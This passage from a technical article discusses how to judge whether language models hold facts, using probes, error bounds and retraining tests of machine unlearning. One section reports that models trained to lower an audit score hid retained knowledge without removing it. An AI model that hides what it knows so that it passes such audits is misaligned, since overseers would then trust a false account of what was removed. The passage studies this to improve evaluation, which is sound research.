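Park and colleagues also used the classifier to change the model's answers. They trained a second classifier to predict which option the model would choose, and then adjusted the hidden state $h$ as little as possible to a new state $h'$ that satisfies

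$$W_{\text{pred}}^{\top} h' = W_{\text{know}}^{\top} h$$

Here $W_{\text{know}}$ holds the weights of the classifier for correct answers and $W_{\text{pred}}$ those of the classifier for the model's choices. The full version also includes constant terms and two settings that strengthen the effect. The adjustment makes the model more likely to choose the option that the first classifier scores highest. On TruthfulQA, it raised Llama's accuracy from 56.7% to as much as 73.5%, close to the first classifier's 76.3%.

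That result shows that the adjustment affects the model's choice, but the improved answers still depend on a classifier trained on labels from the same benchmark. If the classifier learned a rule from those labels, the adjustment will steer the model by that rule. Classifiers trained on one benchmark often failed to help on another, and the successes were mostly between benchmarks that need similar skills. When Qwen answered TruthfulQA questions without answer options, an adjustment trained on the multiple-choice version raised accuracy by 2.5 points, from 41.7% to 44.2%, compared with a gain of 21.3 points on multiple choice.

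## Which claims about knowledge a score can support

The best choice of probe among a plain question, a tuned prompt and a classifier depends on what the researcher wants to claim. A false positive can lead the researcher to conclude wrongly that a model holds a fact, and a miss can lead to the opposite mistake. The table lists five common claims and the errors that could undermine each one.

| Claim | Error to exclude | Suitable test | What would defeat the claim |
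|---|---|---|---|
| The model holds this fact | A false positive on this fact | Several ordinary wordings, chosen in advance, for a fact that is hard to guess | A model that never learned the fact gives the same answer |
| It holds at least this share | More false positives than misses | An untuned prompt, with a ceiling on the guess rate | A guess rate above that ceiling |
| It does not hold this | A miss | The probe with the fewest misses, even if it may teach | A probe that draws out the fact without teaching it |
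| Model A knows more than model B | Error rates that differ between the models | Several kinds of probe, with a control for each model | A reasonable probe that reverses the order |
| It knows more than it says | False positives in the strong test and avoidable misses in the ordinary one | Both tests on the same facts, plus the strong test on a model that never learned them | The untaught model gains as much, or a better question closes the gap |

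### Presence and absence

In the earlier invented example, a researcher used a plain prompt and a tuned one to probe a model that held 300 of 1,000 facts. Sorting the answers by outcome shows why no single prompt suits both kinds of claim.

| Prompt | Correct answers on facts the model holds | Wrong answers on facts it does not hold |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 210 of 245 (86%) | 665 of 755 (88%) |
| Tuned | 270 of 445 (61%) | 525 of 555 (95%) |

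A correct answer to the plain prompt is much better evidence that the model holds the fact than a correct answer to the tuned prompt. The tuned prompt rarely fails on facts the model holds, so a wrong answer to it is better evidence that the model lacks the fact than a wrong answer to the plain prompt.

The advantage for claims of absence comes entirely from the lower miss rate. If the tuned prompt taught nothing extra and kept the plain prompt's false-positive rate of 0.05, 96% of its wrong answers would be on missing facts, slightly more than the 95% with teaching. Researchers testing for absence can therefore tolerate teaching, because it makes the model look as if it knows more than it does and can't make a known fact look missing. A strong probe that may also teach is the cautious choice for these tests. Its failure is evidence that the model lacks the fact, although its success is ambiguous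 because the probe may have taught the answer.

A probe with a higher overall score can still miss facts that a lower-scoring probe finds. AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt scored higher than LPAQA overall, but the model placed Snowdon in Antarctica when given either of their prompts and answered correctly when given LPAQA's. A claim that a model doesn't know a fact is safer if several different probes have failed to retrieve it.

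### Claims about a share

A researcher who can put a ceiling on either error rate can turn a score into a bound. The share of facts held, $k$, is lowest when there are no misses and the false-positive rate is at its ceiling $F$. It is highest when there are no false positives and the miss rate is at its ceiling $M$:

$$\frac{S-F}{1-F} \le k \le \frac{S}{1-M}$$

BERT-base scored 68.0% on capitals with handwritten prompts. If it correctly guesses at most 5% of the capitals it has not stored, it has stored at least 66% of the full set. Some capitals are easy to guess, such as Sarajevo for Sarajevo Canton, but even if it guesses up to 20% correctly, the lower bound is still 60%. BERT-base scored higher on native languages, at 72.2%, but the lower bound there could be only about 30%, because it could guess about 60% of the missing facts correctly by always answering "French".

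The upper bound requires a limit on how many known facts the prompt misses. This limit is harder to justify because a prompt can fail to elicit any of the facts a model knows, as the handwritten citizenship prompt did.

### Testing whether unlearning removed a fact

Machine unlearning is meant to remove particular information from a trained model, often because it is private or dangerous, without retraining the model from scratch. The developer claims that the information is no longer in the model. Ordinary questions are a poor test of this claim because the model may have learned only not to output the answer.

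Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal by asking what would have happened if the fact had been different. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If a process has removed this fact, the model's parameters should be no different from what they would have been had the true year been 1949, apart from the randomness of training. Formally,

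$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

where $Y$ is the answer, treated as a random variable, $\theta$ stands for the parameters after the original training, and $U$ is the unlearning process. This avoids the earlier problem with mutual information, which could not tell trained BERT from random BERT. The parameters of a random network do not depend on what the true answer is, so under this definition it holds nothing. Deeb and Roger apply the definition only to facts that are practically impossible to guess.

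Nobody can compute this quantity for a large model, so they approximate it with a test:

1. Choose facts that reveal almost nothing about one another and split them into five groups of 157.
2. Apply the unlearning method to all five groups.
3. Retrain the model on four of the groups, 628 facts in total.
4. Ask multiple-choice questions about the fifth group.

Retraining on the 628 facts should also bring back the other 157 if unlearning only taught the model to withhold such facts, but not if unlearning removed them.

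Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B. The first, gradient difference, trains the model to make the unwanted text less likely and keep other text likely. The second, RMU, disturbs the model's hidden states when it reads the unwanted text. The third trains the model on wrong answers. They measured the result as a recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on the fifth group after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining.

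For facts learned in the original training, such as the years of historical events, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, as long as unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. Most of the information was therefore still in the model.

The rate includes lucky guesses, because each question has four options. Suppose the original model scored 70% and the unlearned one 61.6%, a recovery rate of 88%. With a guess rate of 25% and no misses, the models would hold 60% and about 49% of the facts, so about 81% of the knowledge would have survived, which barely changes the conclusion.

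### Birthdays that did not come back

Deeb and Roger also trained the model on invented birth years for randomly generated names, then tried to remove them. The recovery rate was again high after RMU, but it was below 35% after the other two methods.

A model that had never learned these birthdays could serve as a control. After the same retraining, it scored at most 31.2%, compared with 25% for random choice. The 31.2% is the best result from several training settings, and each result has a margin of error of up to 5.5 points, so retraining may have taught the model nothing about the remaining birthdays. If the original model answered nearly all the questions correctly, a control score of 31.2% would correspond to a recovery rate of about 32%. A recovery rate below 35% is therefore close to what a model without the facts would achieve.

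This supports a claim of absence only if retraining would have revealed hidden birthdays. The RMU result suggests that it can, and Deeb and Roger also tested a harder case. They taught a model the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, until it reached 98% accuracy, and then applied unlearning only to the second half. Accuracy fell to 35% on the birthdays meant to be forgotten and was 82% on those meant to be kept. Retraining raised the first figure to 83%. That is still below 98%, even though unlearning had not changed the layers that learned the birthdays, so retraining may have missed some surviving facts.

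Deeb and Roger acknowledge that retraining might fail if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model. They also suspect that facts added late in training are easier to remove, so the birthday result should not be generalised to facts learned in the original training.

A small flaw in the data once reversed the birthday result. An earlier version of the dataset listed a few names twice, with different birth years, and with that version retraining recovered the information after unlearning. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and most of the recovery disappeared for gradient difference and training on wrong answers. They report the change but do not explain it.

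### When a test teaches

For facts from the original training, Deeb and Roger had no untaught model to use as a control. They relied instead on choosing independent facts, and cut one set of questions about hazardous knowledge from 3,260 to 785 to remove overlaps.

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, show why a control matters. They made a multiple-choice version of TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors, and tested Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU existed and so could not have known anything about these authors. Training Phi-1.5 on 100 to 500 of the multiple-choice questions significantly raised its accuracy on others. This version has ten questions per author, so unless the split kept authors separate, some of the gain could come from training and test questions about the same authors. In either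 case, the same gain in an unlearned model would look like recovered knowledge.

Prompts raise the same problem. Feng and colleagues tuned a prefix on a model they had trained on the answers to a biology test. When they placed the prefix before the same questions for the original model, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They take this as evidence that the prefix injected information. But they tuned it on only seven questions, so it could also have helped the original model with the multiple-choice format, and the score alone does not distinguish these explanations.

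The score also depends on the answer format. With a tuned prefix, accuracy on the same biology test was 53.9% when Feng and colleagues compared the probabilities of the four option letters, but 26.3% when they checked the model's free-form answers. The first result alone would be weak evidence that a user could get the information out of the model.

Feng and colleagues recommend that tests inject as little information as possible and that researchers report an "injection budget". This is good advice for showing that unlearning failed, which means showing that the facts are still present. A strict budget could be a mistake for showing that unlearning worked, because it might exclude the probe that would have exposed the surviving facts. A researcher could test with both a strict and a larger budget, and treat the result as unresolved if the probe succeeds only with the larger one.

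Feng and colleagues suggest testing for memorisation. They consider a positive result strong evidence that the information is present, and a negative one inconclusive. One test searches for the shortest prompt that makes the model produce a given text, then divides the length of the text by the length of the prompt. A ratio above 1 means the model produced more tokens than the prompt contained. For the hazardous biology answers, the median ratio was 2.50 before unlearning and 1.25 after RMU. The test cannot help with LAMA's facts because each answer is one token, so the ratio can never exceed 1.

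### Checking tests on models with known histories

Researchers can measure a test's errors directly if they know which models have learned the facts. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) trained 30 models on data that included a set of TOFU facts and 30 on similar data without them. They checked how well 12 measures of knowledge separated the two groups.

The AUC ranged from 0.71, for the probability of a paraphrased answer, to 0.95. At 0.71, a randomly chosen untaught model would score higher than a taught one 29% of the time. A common measure of word overlap reached only 0.79, partly because a model can match the wording of an answer without knowing the fact in it. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) extended the comparison to 20 measures. The measure with the best combined score for separating the groups and withstanding later changes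 to the model was based on activation patching, in which researchers transplant internal states and see how the output changes.

A test that distinguishes models taught a fact from models that weren't can still fail to show that a model lacks that knowledge. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) trained small models on made-up facts and trained matching models without them. They then produced 820 unlearned versions and checked whether each still assigned higher probability to the unlearned facts than to comparable facts it had never seen.

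This screen detected surviving knowledge in 498 versions. It found none in the other 322, but only 28.0% of these were statistically equivalent to a model that had never learned the facts, within the variation expected from repeating the training. A claim that knowledge is absent requires this kind of equivalence, because a weak test can easily miss knowledge that remains.

Even the stricter standard can give the wrong result. Yang and Yeung took models that still held the facts and made the supposedly forgotten answers less likely in the output. The screen, used alone, accepted these models in 28 of 45 cases, and in 12 they passed every test that did not involve further training.

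Some facts also have no clear threshold for forgetting. When other training data makes a fact guessable, a model that never saw it may still give it a high probability. On TOFU, the untaught model gave the facts to be forgotten much higher probability than new ones, so the screen rejected every unlearned version. If an unlearned model had to do as badly on these facts as on completely new ones, it would have to do worse than a model that never learned them.

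### When a model seems to know more than it says

An unlearned model that answers ordinary questions badly but recovers after retraining is a clear candidate for hidden knowledge. The claim holds only if the strong test did not teach the answers and the ordinary test gave the model a fair chance. *Inside-Out* had weaknesses in both tests, since its classifier learned from labels and its output-based methods had no such training. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* avoided training a probe, but its passages may contain clues to the answers.

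Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, made the first comparison for 398 publicly released unlearned models. Their measure, J-Access, uses questions about an author that leave out the author's name. It includes only questions where the model doesn't produce the name. For these, it translates the hidden states of the model's middle and later layers into words and checks whether part of the name is among the ten most strongly supported words. They scaled the results so that a model never taught about the authors scores 0 and the original model scores 1.

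The median was 0.69, and 85% of the models were above the untaught level, 73% of them significantly so. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026), another recent audit, reaches a similar conclusion. It estimates the information that the original and unlearned models share about the forgotten data, and finds that a significant amount remains. However, a name in the hidden states does not show that the model still holds a particular fact about the author.

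Song and colleagues therefore also retrained some of the models on part of the forgotten material and tested them on other authors. They gave the untaught model the same retraining and subtracted its gains. Models with higher J-Access scores recovered more (a rank correlation of 0.35) and needed fewer training steps (−0.70). The correlation with recovery fell to 0.18 among models that had passed a standard behavioural test of forgetting.

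J-Access also stopped being a reliable sign of forgetting once Song and colleagues trained models to lower it. The training made the knowledge harder to detect without removing it. The average score fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of forgotten answers that returned after retraining rose from 28.3% to 38.7%.

### Which model knows more

A comparison between models can fail even if the prompt and questions are identical, because each model has its own miss and false-positive rates. Zhong and colleagues compared three models with five methods, the last of which fine-tunes all the model's parameters on the example facts. The scores are for the reduced test set mentioned earlier.

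| Method | BERT-large | RoBERTa | ALBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten prompt | 32.2% | 23.6% | 27.4% |
| LPAQA | 36.2% | 29.3% | 29.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 44.5% | 38.6% | 33.2% |
| OptiPrompt | 52.7% | 47.8% | 44.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 54.9% | 52.3% | 52.8% |

BERT-large scores 8.6 points higher than RoBERTa with handwritten prompts, but the prompts may suit BERT better. To use invented rates, BERT-large would score 32.2% if it held 40% of the facts, missed 30% of those and correctly guessed 7% of the rest. RoBERTa would score 23.6% if it held 50%, missed 58% of those and correctly guessed about 5% of the rest. The model with the lower score could therefore hold more facts.

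By the bounds above, BERT-large holds at least 28.6% of the facts if its false-positive rate is at most 5%. To be certain that RoBERTa holds fewer, we would also need to know that its miss rate is below about 18%, and nobody has measured that rate.

After fine-tuning, BERT-large's lead over RoBERTa shrinks to 2.6 points. Fine-tuning may have drawn out facts that RoBERTa held and the handwritten prompts missed, or it may have taught RoBERTa more new answers than it taught BERT-large. The random-weights controls slightly favor the second explanation, since they score 21.4% for RoBERTa and 19.6% for BERT-large. But subtracting these scores would not show which model knows more either, because of the weaknesses described earlier.

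Whether RoBERTa or ALBERT scores higher depends on the method. ALBERT leads with handwritten prompts, LPAQA and fine-tuning, while RoBERTa leads with AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt. Subtracting the control leaves RoBERTa ahead with OptiPrompt, 28.2 points to 27.7, and ALBERT ahead with fine-tuning, 31.7 to 30.9. These results don't support the claim that either model knows more.

BERT-large comes first with all five methods. This agreement is better evidence than any single score because the methods have different weaknesses. However, they all test facts found in Wikipedia, BERT's main training text. Zhong and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa and ALBERT may store fewer facts because they were trained on more varied text. BERT-large may therefore hold more facts from Wikipedia without knowing more in general.

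### From a total to a single fact

A corrected total estimates how many facts a model holds but does not identify which ones. Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and a good control indicates that about 150 of those answers are false positives. The model then appears to hold about 450 of the facts it got right. A randomly chosen correct answer has about a 75% chance of reflecting a stored fact, but the chance for a particular answer could be much higher or lower.

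Zhong and colleagues note that their analysis cannot show how BERT reached a particular answer. BERT might have given a common answer, used a link between names and answers that the prompt learned from the examples, used something it already associated with the name, or recalled a fact about the subject. Its answer about Jens Evensen's citizenship was ambiguous in this way.

Agreement between prompts is evidence of knowledge, but it is not conclusive. BERT answered "Belgrade" to all four prompts about the birthplace of Peter I of Serbia, one of the hard facts, but it could have done so by naming the capital of the country in the king's title.

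The same gap between totals and individual facts appears in unlearned models. Song and colleagues found that J-Access helped predict how much a model would recover, but not which facts. Its AUC for individual facts was 0.504, almost exactly chance. The best alternative, the probability the model assigned to the answer before retraining, reached only 0.582. Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning often blocks a route shared by many facts, so reopening it affects them together. A claim about one fact needs evidence about that fact, such as several untaught models that fail on it after the same retraining.
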